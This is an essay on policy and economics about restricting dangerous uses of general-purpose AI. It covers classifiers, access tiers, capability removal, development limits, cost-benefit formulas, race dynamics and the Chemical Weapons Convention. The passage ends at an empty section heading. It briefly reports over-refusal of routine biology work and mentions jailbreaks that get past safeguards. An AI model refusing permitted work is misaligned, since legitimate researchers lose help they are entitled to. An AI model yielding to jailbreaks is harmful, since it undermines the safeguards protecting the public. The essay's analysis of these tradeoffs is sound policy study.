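# Whether dangerous uses of general-purpose AI can be restricted despite its commercial value

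## What counts as a restriction, and what commercial value has to do with it

A general-purpose AI model is a computer system that can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, summarizing contracts and planning laboratory experiments. Developers sell these abilities together in one product, and a few of the abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Some developers and governments have begun to restrict the dangerous uses. People disagree about how far these restrictions can go, given how much money the same models earn.

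Gene therapy illustrates the difficulty. Many gene therapies use an adeno-associated virus, or AAV, to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. A designer who alters the virus's genes to make it a better carrier needs to know whether its outer shell will still assemble. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported a test of this skill on unpublished AAV candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, yet its most capable ones predicted the results better than specialized protein models did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so a model that predicts it well may still be far from able to design a pathogen. Even so, it is hard to see how a developer could remove the dangerous uses of this ability without losing the medical ones.

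General-purpose AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to AI as a whole, including the knowledge of how to design it. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard University, says that AI tools with promising civilian benefits in biology can also reduce the expertise, time and money that a biological weapon requires.

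The danger of a dual-use model depends on its uplift, the help it gives a would-be attacker beyond what other sources already offer. If a search engine would turn up the same answer in a minute, the model adds almost nothing, and blocking its answer prevents almost no harm.

### Four kinds of restriction

Society can act against misuse at several points. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a chain in which a malicious person gains an ability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. If the harm is fake pornographic images of real people, a developer can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery, a social network can find the images and stop their spread, and a court can punish whoever made them. Anderljung and Hazell prefer later interventions when they are enough, because earlier ones tend to be blunter. For example, a chatbot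 that refuses to write anything about violence will refuse novelists as well as people writing threats. They call this the misuse-use tradeoff, meaning how much harmful use a restriction prevents compared with how much useful activity it blocks.

The tradeoff depends heavily on what a rule restricts, and much confusion in this debate comes from using the word "ban" for four different things.

A use ban forbids a specific use of a technology but leaves the technology available. For example, a law against using AI to make sexual images of children lets everyone else keep using image generators, so legitimate users lose almost nothing. Use bans work mainly through the threat of punishment. That threat may deter a fraudster, but it offers much less protection when an attacker is willing to die or when a single violation could kill a great many people.

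An access restriction limits who may use a capability. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with certain topics blocked, and gives approved organizations the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the blocks lifted. Giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards is called trusted access. For everyone else, a separate AI system called a safety classifier checks for dangerous requests and stops the main model from responding to them. The developer can then refuse the request outright or use a fallback, which passes it to a less capable model. The classifier may block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or a user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards.

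All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and as Anderljung and Hazell point out, the developer cannot undo the release if serious harm follows. Declining to publish the parameters is therefore an access restriction too, and the others depend on it.

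Capability removal means building or training a model so that it lacks a dangerous ability. A developer might leave research on dangerous viruses out of the model's training text. Nobody could then get at the ability by fooling a classifier, but a trusted virologist could not use it either. The AAV result gives some reason to doubt that developers can remove only the dangerous ability. Those models used general biological reasoning to do well at a task they had not been explicitly trained for, so removing the skill might also mean removing a good deal of biology. However, the result comes from one test of one simple trait, which is not enough to settle the question.

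A development limit is a rule against building or releasing models above some level of capability. For example, all the leading developers could agree not to train models beyond a set level. Such a limit blocks good and bad uses alike, since nobody gets the more capable model. Export controls on AI chips resemble a development limit that one country imposes on another, because they make powerful models harder to build regardless of what the builder intends to do with them.

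### The value of AI and the value of the restricted part

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the same quarter had risen nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

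Companies also quote annualized revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months and is not money they have booked. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Growth is not guaranteed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion a month later, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

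Investment is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which buy much of the world's AI computing equipment. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, though not all of it on AI. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic alone has taken on $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of it by the end of 2030. The full amount is roughly eleven times its annualized revenue. These figures are costs, and they reflect what companies and investors expect AI to earn. But a company with obligations on this scale has a strong reason to resist any rule that might slow its sales.

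The cost of a restriction is the value of the uses it removes, minus whatever value people can still get from the next-best option. None of these figures measures that cost. The removed uses may account for a small part of the total value or most of it, and whether dangerous uses can be restricted depends largely on which is the case.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. As a rough estimate, if a safeguard affected 5% of everything Anthropic sold, and every session were worth the same, it would affect $850 million of a $17 billion quarter. The actual loss would be smaller, because a fallback model still answers the blocked requests, and many users will find its answers good enough.

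Counting blocked sessions could also understate the loss, because those sessions may be among the most valuable. Anthropic considers biology and medicine to be AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet even after it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. For a pharmaceutical company, then, the restriction removed nearly all of the product's value. And if a blocked model delays a drug by two years, the harm to patients doesn't appear in the developer's revenue.

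A restriction can also cost a company business outside the blocked topics. To catch new kinds of attack, Anthropic required all customers of its most capable models to let it keep records of their traffic for 30 days, including customers who would never ask about a virus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists this requirement among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter.

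Even a development limit would not eliminate all of AI's value unless it covered models that people already use. A limit set above today's models would leave all of them on the market and remove only the extra value of the models that would have come next. That extra value could still be enormous, and hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts depend on it.

### The argument that broad restrictions are infeasible

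Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still doubt that anyone can restrict it much. Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. The dangerous uses and the valuable uses of general-purpose AI draw on the same abilities.
2. So stopping the dangerous uses means giving up much of the value of the useful ones.
3. Companies and states do not give up that much value, above all when their rivals will not.
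4. So companies and states will not adopt broad restrictions, or will not keep them for long.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He says that if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries holds back, authoritarian countries will carry on and nobody has a meaningful way to stop them. He expects AI to earn trillions of dollars a year and thinks that "such a glittering prize" makes restraint of any kind very hard. As evidence, he points out that policymakers in the United States have largely rejected even modest proposals.

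Amodei knows the market well, but he also has a stake in it, since a development limit would bind Anthropic. The measure he favors instead, denying chips to authoritarian states, would mainly burden chipmakers and foreign competitors. His argument could still be right, but each step needs independent support.

The AAV test supports the claim that dangerous and valuable uses draw on the same abilities, but it doesn't show whether they involve the same requests. If the requests differ, a developer may be able to separate the uses by restricting what customers can ask for, even where it could not separate them inside the model. In computer security, for example, finding a flaw in a program takes the same expertise as writing the code that exploits it. Yet according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers may use version 5.1 of Fable to search for flaws but not to develop exploits. Evidence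 is needed to determine how well such restrictions work, in security or in biology.

It is especially easy to confuse AI's total value with the slice a restriction would remove when inferring a large loss of value from shared abilities. The argument that nobody will restrict AI because it is worth trillions mistakenly treats every restriction as a limit on development. Amodei calls a slowdown untenable, but in the same essay he welcomes the fact that some companies have said they will pay meaningful commercial costs to keep their models from assisting bioterrorism. His argument is therefore mainly about limits on development. Extending it to use bans or access restrictions requires showing that those would also remove a large slice of AI's value.

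The claim about rivals has some support in what Anthropic has told investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz reads the filing as also making clear that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced development by itself. It will admit outside evaluators, but the rest of what it terms "pacing the frontier" must apply across the industry. A company can evidently believe in the danger and still decline to hold back alone. Yet Anthropic also chose to sell a model with safeguards that it knew would annoy paying customers. The two decisions are consistent if companies will give up a little commercial value on their own, but a lot only when their rivals do the same. In that case, whether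 a company would restrict a use alone would depend heavily on how much value it stood to lose.

### What "feasible" means

People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether a restriction is feasible, because "feasible" can mean several things. Four of those meanings matter here, and a restriction can be feasible in some senses but not others.

- Can anyone tell harmful use from useful use? A classifier might do it from the wording of a request, a vetting office from the identity of the user, or an inspector from what a laboratory is making. Where nobody can, a restriction has to cover both uses or neither.
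- Can somebody bear the cost? This depends on the size of the slice and also on who loses it. A loss that a developer hardly notices could finish a small biotechnology firm whose work falls entirely within the blocked area. When a restriction is worth its cost to society as a whole is a further question, with a theory of its own.
- Can the people with the power to make the rule get it adopted? One company can change its own product in an afternoon, while a law needs a majority and a treaty needs the consent of governments that distrust each other. In the United States the safeguards on the most advanced models remain mostly voluntary, according to the Belfer Center, so one developer's decision does not bind the next.
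- Can they keep it up? Users look for jailbreaks, competitors offer the blocked service, and companies under financial pressure reconsider. Capabilities also spread: if an open-weight model with the same ability appears a year later, a restriction on the original may go on costing its developer money long after it has stopped preventing much harm.

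## When a restriction is worth its cost: the theory

A restriction benefits society if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the useful activity it blocks plus the cost of running it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, express this as a formula and use it to ask when developers and governments should restrict what AI can do. They may still not adopt a restriction that passes this test, because it often burdens different people from those it protects.

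### Where to intervene

The misuse chain runs from capability to harm to response, and an AI model is usually only part of the capability. Someone who wants to poison people needs ingredients, equipment and a way to spread the toxin, as well as its design. A government can therefore make the attack harder without restricting AI, for instance by requiring chemical suppliers to screen orders. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, a measure motivated partly by concerns about AI-enabled bioweapons.

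Early interventions can also make later ones work better. If a developer keeps a log of what its model produced and for whom, the police have a better chance of catching an attacker. Honest users lose some privacy, but the model remains just as useful to them.

How early to intervene depends on the misuse. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, an AI system for discovering drugs, and reversed the setting that penalized toxicity. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, the system generated more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Nobody can defend every place where an attacker might release such a substance, and punishment comes after people have died. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favor restricting the ability to design these toxins. A developer could offer the model only as an online service that withholds the most toxic designs,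 with an approval process for researchers who need them to develop antidotes. Some people could still build their own version, since the MegaSyn researchers used public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more, but they still see a benefit in reducing the number of people who can design the toxins.

Spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to its victim, calls for the opposite approach. A language model cannot easily distinguish such a message from an ordinary marketing email, so a rule against writing them would block much legitimate work. The recipient's email software has more information and can check, for example, whether the sender's address imitates a colleague's.

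### The formula

Call the total harm from misuse *H* and the total value of legitimate use *V*. Suppose a restriction removes a fraction *h* of the harm and a fraction *v* of the value. It then prevents *hH* of harm and costs *vV* of useful activity, so it is worthwhile when *hH* > *vV*. Dividing both sides by *vV* gives:

(*H* ÷ *V*) × (*h* ÷ *v*) > 1

Anderljung and Hazell call *H* ÷ *V* the Value Ratio. It rises with the number of misuses and their average harm, and falls with the number of legitimate uses and their average value. They call *h* ÷ *v* the Targetedness Ratio, and their equation splits it into two parts. The first compares the share of misuses that the restriction catches with the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. The second compares how much the restriction changes the misuses it catches with how much it changes the legitimate uses it catches.

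The paper's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio gives *v* ÷ *h*, the inverse of its equation. The equation must be the intended version, because a better-aimed restriction should get a higher score.

The derivation ignores fixed costs, such as the cost of building a safety classifier. A restriction that prevents $1,000 of harm and blocks $100 of useful activity scores 10, but it isn't worth building if that costs $1 million. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that society should be willing to pay more to design a well-targeted restriction when the possible harm is very large.

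Good targeting can make up for a low Value Ratio. An access restriction that removed 90% of the harm and 1% of the value would have a Targetedness Ratio of 90. It would be worthwhile even if the value of legitimate use were 80 times the harm from misuse. A development limit, by contrast, keeps the more capable model from everyone, so its Targetedness Ratio is about 1. It is worthwhile only if the model would do more harm than good. However, people who want development limits usually worry about more than misuse, and any other harms a limit prevents should be counted too.

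### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 requests about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier stops 95 of the dangerous ones. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so it also blocks 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Because dangerous requests are so rare, it blocks about 526 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops, even though it would look accurate in a test with equal numbers of each kind.

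If each blocked harmless request costs $1, the classifier is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous request prevents at least $526 of harm. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier blocks about 53 harmless requests for each dangerous one, so the break-even value falls to about $53.

A fallback model lowers the break-even value further. If it preserves four-fifths of the value of the blocked requests, each false positive costs 20 cents, and the break-even value at the 5% rate drops from $526 to about $105. This assumes that the fallback gives an attacker nothing useful. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) calls the refusal rate too coarse a measure of a safeguard because how much useful performance survives also matters, not only how often the safeguard steps in.

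For most crimes, one could estimate the average harm and compare it with these thresholds. That is harder for mass-casualty attacks, because almost no dangerous request leads to one, but a single attack could do more harm than all other misuse combined. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of harm. If stopping one dangerous request lowers the chance of an attack by one in a million, stopping it is worth $1 million, about 1,900 times the break-even value at the 5% rate. If it lowers the chance by one in ten billion, stopping it is worth $100, which is enough to justify the classifier with the 0.5% rate but not the one with the 5% rate.

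Nobody knows which of those probabilities is more accurate. Goldstein and Sastry write in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether concerns about malicious use misestimate its likelihood and severity, and even expert forecasts rest largely on judgment. The relevant probability is also smaller than the chance that a dangerous request leads to an attack, because only the model's uplift counts and because someone who tries repeatedly may get past the restriction. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

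The $1 cost is uncertain too. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks and describes them as a real burden on legitimate research, but a refusal is hard to price. Most refusals may delay a student by a minute, while a few might delay a vaccine. If the average cost were $1,000, the break-even value at the 5% rate would be $526,000 per dangerous request. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an attack would still justify the classifier, but a one-in-ten-million reduction would not.

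With this much uncertainty, lowering the false-positive rate is probably the best use of effort. Cutting the rate by a factor of ten cuts the break-even value by the same factor, whatever the chance of an attack. Developers can also measure false positives, unlike attacks that haven't happened.

### When to restrict capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell admit that capability restrictions are "often a blunt tool." A developer sees a request but usually not its purpose. For example, a question about how to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the security team responsible for that network. Someone who intervenes later can see what the person did with the answer. This is partly why societies mostly deal with crime by punishing it instead of taking away the means. Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that strengthen the case for an exception:

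- Interventions at later stages don't work well enough. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Defending against them is difficult and relying on retaliation is dangerous, so states try to stop them from spreading.
- The harm is large. It may be large compared with the benefits, as with an app built to remove the clothes from photographs of people. Or it may be large in absolute terms, as with new toxins, even if the same software does more good than harm overall.
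- There is a targeted way to restrict the capability. A developer could look at a user's behavior over many requests, for instance, and investigate only people who repeatedly ask for suspicious things.

In their summary for a general audience, Anderljung and Hazell say that the case for restrictions is strongest when "some or all" of these conditions hold, so they do not require every condition to be met. The 2025 version concludes, a little more cautiously than the original, that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" where the conditions apply.

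Because of the condition about later stages, the formula counts only the harm that would remain after other defenses. If DNA suppliers screened every order reliably, a chatbot's help with designing a virus would do less harm, and the case for blocking biologists' questions would be weaker. Unreliable screening makes that case stronger, even if the chatbot is the same.

### Who pays and who benefits

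A restriction can pass the test and still have few supporters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule costs each of 50 drug companies $1 million and gives each of 300 million people extra safety worth 50 cents. The gains are $150 million and the losses $50 million. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would write to a politician over 50 cents. The companies can also name projects that the rule delayed, but nobody can identify the attack it prevented.

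Concentrated interests can also favor restrictions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics warn government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. A large company may benefit from a rule that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who had neither sold nor used the model. Economists call this an externality, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on third parties. Externalities can change a developer's decision even when the developer knows exactly how dangerous its product is. Suppose the classifier prevents $1,000 of harm each time it stops a dangerous request, and the developer would have borne $100 of that harm through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Stopping the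 request costs $53 at the 0.5% false-positive rate and $526 at the higher rate, so society gains at either rate. If the developer bears the full cost of the false positives, it gains only at the 0.5% rate, because it saves only $100 per request stopped.

But customers bear much of the cost of false positives, too. If the developer lost only ten cents for each dollar of value that its customers lost, it would use the classifier even at the 5% rate. A company may therefore restrict too little or too much, depending on which costs it bears. A company that fears a scandal more than it values its sales to biologists could block a lot of useful research.

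A government can try to correct this with a tax, but general-purpose AI is hard to tax accurately because one model serves every industry. A tax on the model would charge a law firm for risks that come from virology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman model a related problem, in which many industries adopt a risky technology. They find that when firms do not bear all the damage from misuse, a rule that treats every industry alike helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they suggest combining a tax with rules that confine the technology to low-risk industries. Enforcing such rules on a chatbot, however, means finding out what each customer is doing, which brings back the problem of telling useful requests from harmful ones.

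### Rivals who would restrict only together

Competition is another obstacle. A developer that restricts a use on its own may lose customers without protecting anyone, because attackers can turn to a rival.

Imagine two firms that would each earn $10 million with no restrictions and no attacks. Restricting a dangerous use costs a firm $1 million in sales. If only one firm restricts the use, it loses another $2 million in business to its rival. If either firm leaves the use open, attackers use that firm's model and both firms lose money, perhaps because the public turns against AI. The table shows one firm's earnings, in millions of dollars, for different sizes of that shared loss.

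| Harm to each firm if either leaves the use open | Both restrict | Neither restricts | Only this firm restricts | Only its rival restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

When the harm is $2 million, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $9 million if both restrict the use and $8 million if neither does. But if only one restricts it, the other earns $10 million, so an unenforced promise to restrict will probably not last. A common rule solves the problem if it makes cheating unprofitable. If inspectors catch half of all violations, for example, the fine must exceed $2 million to outweigh the extra $1 million a cheat would earn.

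When the harm is $5 million, a firm whose rival restricts the use earns $9 million by restricting it too and $7 million by leaving it open. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each firm wants to restrict if the other will, but not alone, because it would then earn only $2 million. A common rule mostly has to assure each firm that the other will restrict, and inspections without heavy fines might be enough.

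When the harm to the firms is only $0.5 million, they earn more without the rule. The harm to everyone else could still be large enough to make the rule worth having, but the firms will not agree to it, and a government that wants it must overcome their opposition.

A common rule also fails if it leaves out a developer whose model is good enough for the attackers. Suppose the harm is $2 million and a third developer still allows the dangerous use. The two firms that follow the rule still suffer the harm, so each earns at most $7 million, compared with $8 million if neither had restricted the use. They may also lose customers to the third developer. An agreement between two countries likewise protects them only while nobody outside it offers the same dangerous ability.

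Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI development as a whole. It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. That statement fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both a company loses by slowing down alone. The two games differ in whether a company would cheat once its rivals had slowed down, which affects how much enforcement a framework would need.

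Fudenberg and Koh analyze this choice mathematically. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Whether restraint can last depends on the "effective hazard," a single number for how risky it is to race:

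- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, and lasting restraint at the safe pace is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable, but restraint is.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit if both firms race. If it slows until its rival catches up and the race then resumes, it earns 0.3396. By the same arithmetic, it would earn about 0.370 if the rival also slowed after catching up. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do.

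The top range in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no counterpart in the table, where restricting alone is never worthwhile. They assume that the danger comes from the most capable AI, so a leader can reduce it by slowing down alone. Misuse often works differently, because an attacker can use any model that is good enough, whether or not it comes from the leading company. A leader therefore has more reason to restrict alone when only its model has the dangerous ability.

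Secrecy makes cooperation harder. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms in their model hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay allows a firm that cheats to build a bigger lead before its rival can react. If the hazard is moderate, restraint lasts only when the delay is short enough. They also point out that restraint would be easier if firms counted some of society's losses as their own, which suggests that making developers liable for harm could help with competition as well as externalities.

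Real people do not always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The risk fell only on the person who took it, unlike the risk of an attack that hurts everyone. Still, the results suggest that warnings about danger may do less to slow a race than evidence that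 the other side is slowing down.

The companies' policies partly follow this logic. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first category includes its safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

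An earlier version of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this version also had an escape clause, which let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. They agree that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

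## Weapons treaties that left civilian industry in place

Governments have already agreed on common rules for some technologies with both civilian and military uses. Treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons prohibit weapons that a country can make with civilian tools, yet chemical plants, drug companies and nuclear power stations have kept operating. Governments have found it much harder to enforce the bans than to bear their economic cost, and several have broken them.

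### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. The negotiators could not simply ban the ingredients, because nearly all of them also go into products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. One of them, thiodiglycol, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink and can also be used to make mustard gas.

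The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the general purpose criterion, which bans chemicals by intended purpose rather than by substance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a purpose the treaty permits, and in a type and amount that fit that purpose.

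The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an ink factory to own a tank of thiodiglycol. If an army buys the same tank to make mustard gas, the tank is legally a chemical weapon before the army makes any gas. The treaty also requires the amount of a chemical to fit its permitted use, which helps outsiders judge a buyer's purpose. A factory that needs five tons a year for its ink but orders 500 would have to explain the difference. Because the ban does not depend on a list of chemicals, a government cannot escape it by inventing a new poison.

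The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what companies must report and where inspectors go. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons," according to the treaty text published by the Parliament of Canada. In general, the more useful a chemical is to industry, the more of it a company can make before having to report it. The table gives the yearly amounts.

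| Category | Example | Companies report above | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and close precursors with little or no commercial use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams | At least yearly above a set amount |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large commercial uses | Phosphorus trichloride, an ingredient of insecticides | 30 metric tons | Above 200 metric tons |
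| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, in nail polish remover | 200 metric tons, or 30 for some types | Above 200 metric tons |

A site that makes, processes or uses more than one metric ton of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, according to *Schedule 2 products*, company guidance from the Belgian region of Wallonia. Inspectors may visit once the amount passes ten tons, according to *Thresholds*, from NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rules for Schedule 3 chemicals are looser. US regulations require a plant to report only a range for its output, such as 30 to 200 tons, according to BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*.

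Inspectors give a Schedule 2 site 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They look at the equipment, take samples and check the company's records. They also negotiate an agreement with the site about where they may go and what they may sample. For example, a company with a secret catalyst can offer its raw materials and its finished product for testing, but not the mixture in between. A Schedule 2 site has to accept at most two routine inspections a year.

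A government could avoid all this by making weapons at an undeclared site. Any member can therefore request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* calls the whole system the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty.

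### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

American chemical companies had not always favored such treaties. Some of them made chemical weapons during the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War then convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputations.

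The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this partly to how bad opposing a ban would have looked. The companies also no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and they expected to get a better treaty if they helped write it.

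The chemical industry helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1991 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts asked for inspections to cover more plants, because the draft rules applied mainly to makers of dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries, and a wider system would spread the burden. The negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government had at first favored it but later helped narrow it, because some sensitive military sites also made or stored the listed chemicals.

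Staying out of the treaty would also have been expensive, because members restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. Manufacturers estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States failed to ratify, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. A rule like this makes joining more attractive as more countries join, which helps when rivals will accept restrictions only if the others do.

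The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association might be backing the treaty in the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Frederick Webber, the association's president, called such charges "shameful" at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and said the industry had long supported strict export controls.

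At the same hearing the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, argued that the treaty would hurt thousands of small firms that the association did not represent. He cited former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had said that large companies' skill in handling regulation is a barrier to smaller ones. The high thresholds addressed much of this concern, which is reasonable for any complicated rule. Senator Joe Biden told the committee that about 2,000 companies would have obligations and that 90% of them would only have to fill in a brief form. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, denied opposing the treaty and said it expected no effect on its members, according to FAS's *Business backs the CWC*.

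### What compliance cost

Predictions of the cost varied widely. One company spent about $10,000 preparing for a trial inspection, while the Defense Department thought a large site with many secrets might spend $200,000 to $500,000. An opponent of ratification told the Senate that direct costs to industry would exceed $200 million a year, according to the debate record on govinfo.

The first real inspections of American companies took place in 2000. Brock (2000) told Congress in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* that the first seven companies had reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000. Nobody had audited the figures, and the companies counted different things. For instance, one included the business it lost by suspending production during the visit. These sites handled the more dangerous chemicals, so Brock expected inspections elsewhere to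 cost less.

The companies also believed they had protected their trade secrets. One covered the labels on its pipes, and another moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a room the inspectors would not enter. None reported bad publicity.

According to Webber, about 200 American facilities had both reporting and inspection duties. Inspecting all of them every year at the highest reported cost would total $21.4 million, or about 0.006% of the industry's annual sales of more than $365 billion. Even the opponents' figure of $200 million was only about 0.05% of sales, and a third of the sales that manufacturers expected to put at risk by staying out of the treaty. The paperwork has also remained modest. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, estimates it at 15,815 hours a year for 725 respondents, or about 22 hours each.

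These costs were low because the treaty required companies to give up almost nothing they sold. They had to prove that they were not making weapons but could go on making everything else.

### Violations of the chemical treaty

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW's members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria from stronger action. In July 2025, after a change of government had given inspectors better access, the OPCW (2025) said it had "no doubt" that the previous authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the size of their program.

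The agency described those attempts as unsuccessful, but it still had much to learn. More than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's program, according to the OPCW (2026), and inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025. Allegations of chemical weapons use had also been growing worldwide, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

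Inspectors knew for years that Syria was cheating but could not stop it or see the whole program. Still, the known violation was a government's military program, and it does not suggest that ordinary chemical companies have diverted their products on a large scale.

### The biological treaty and its missing inspectors

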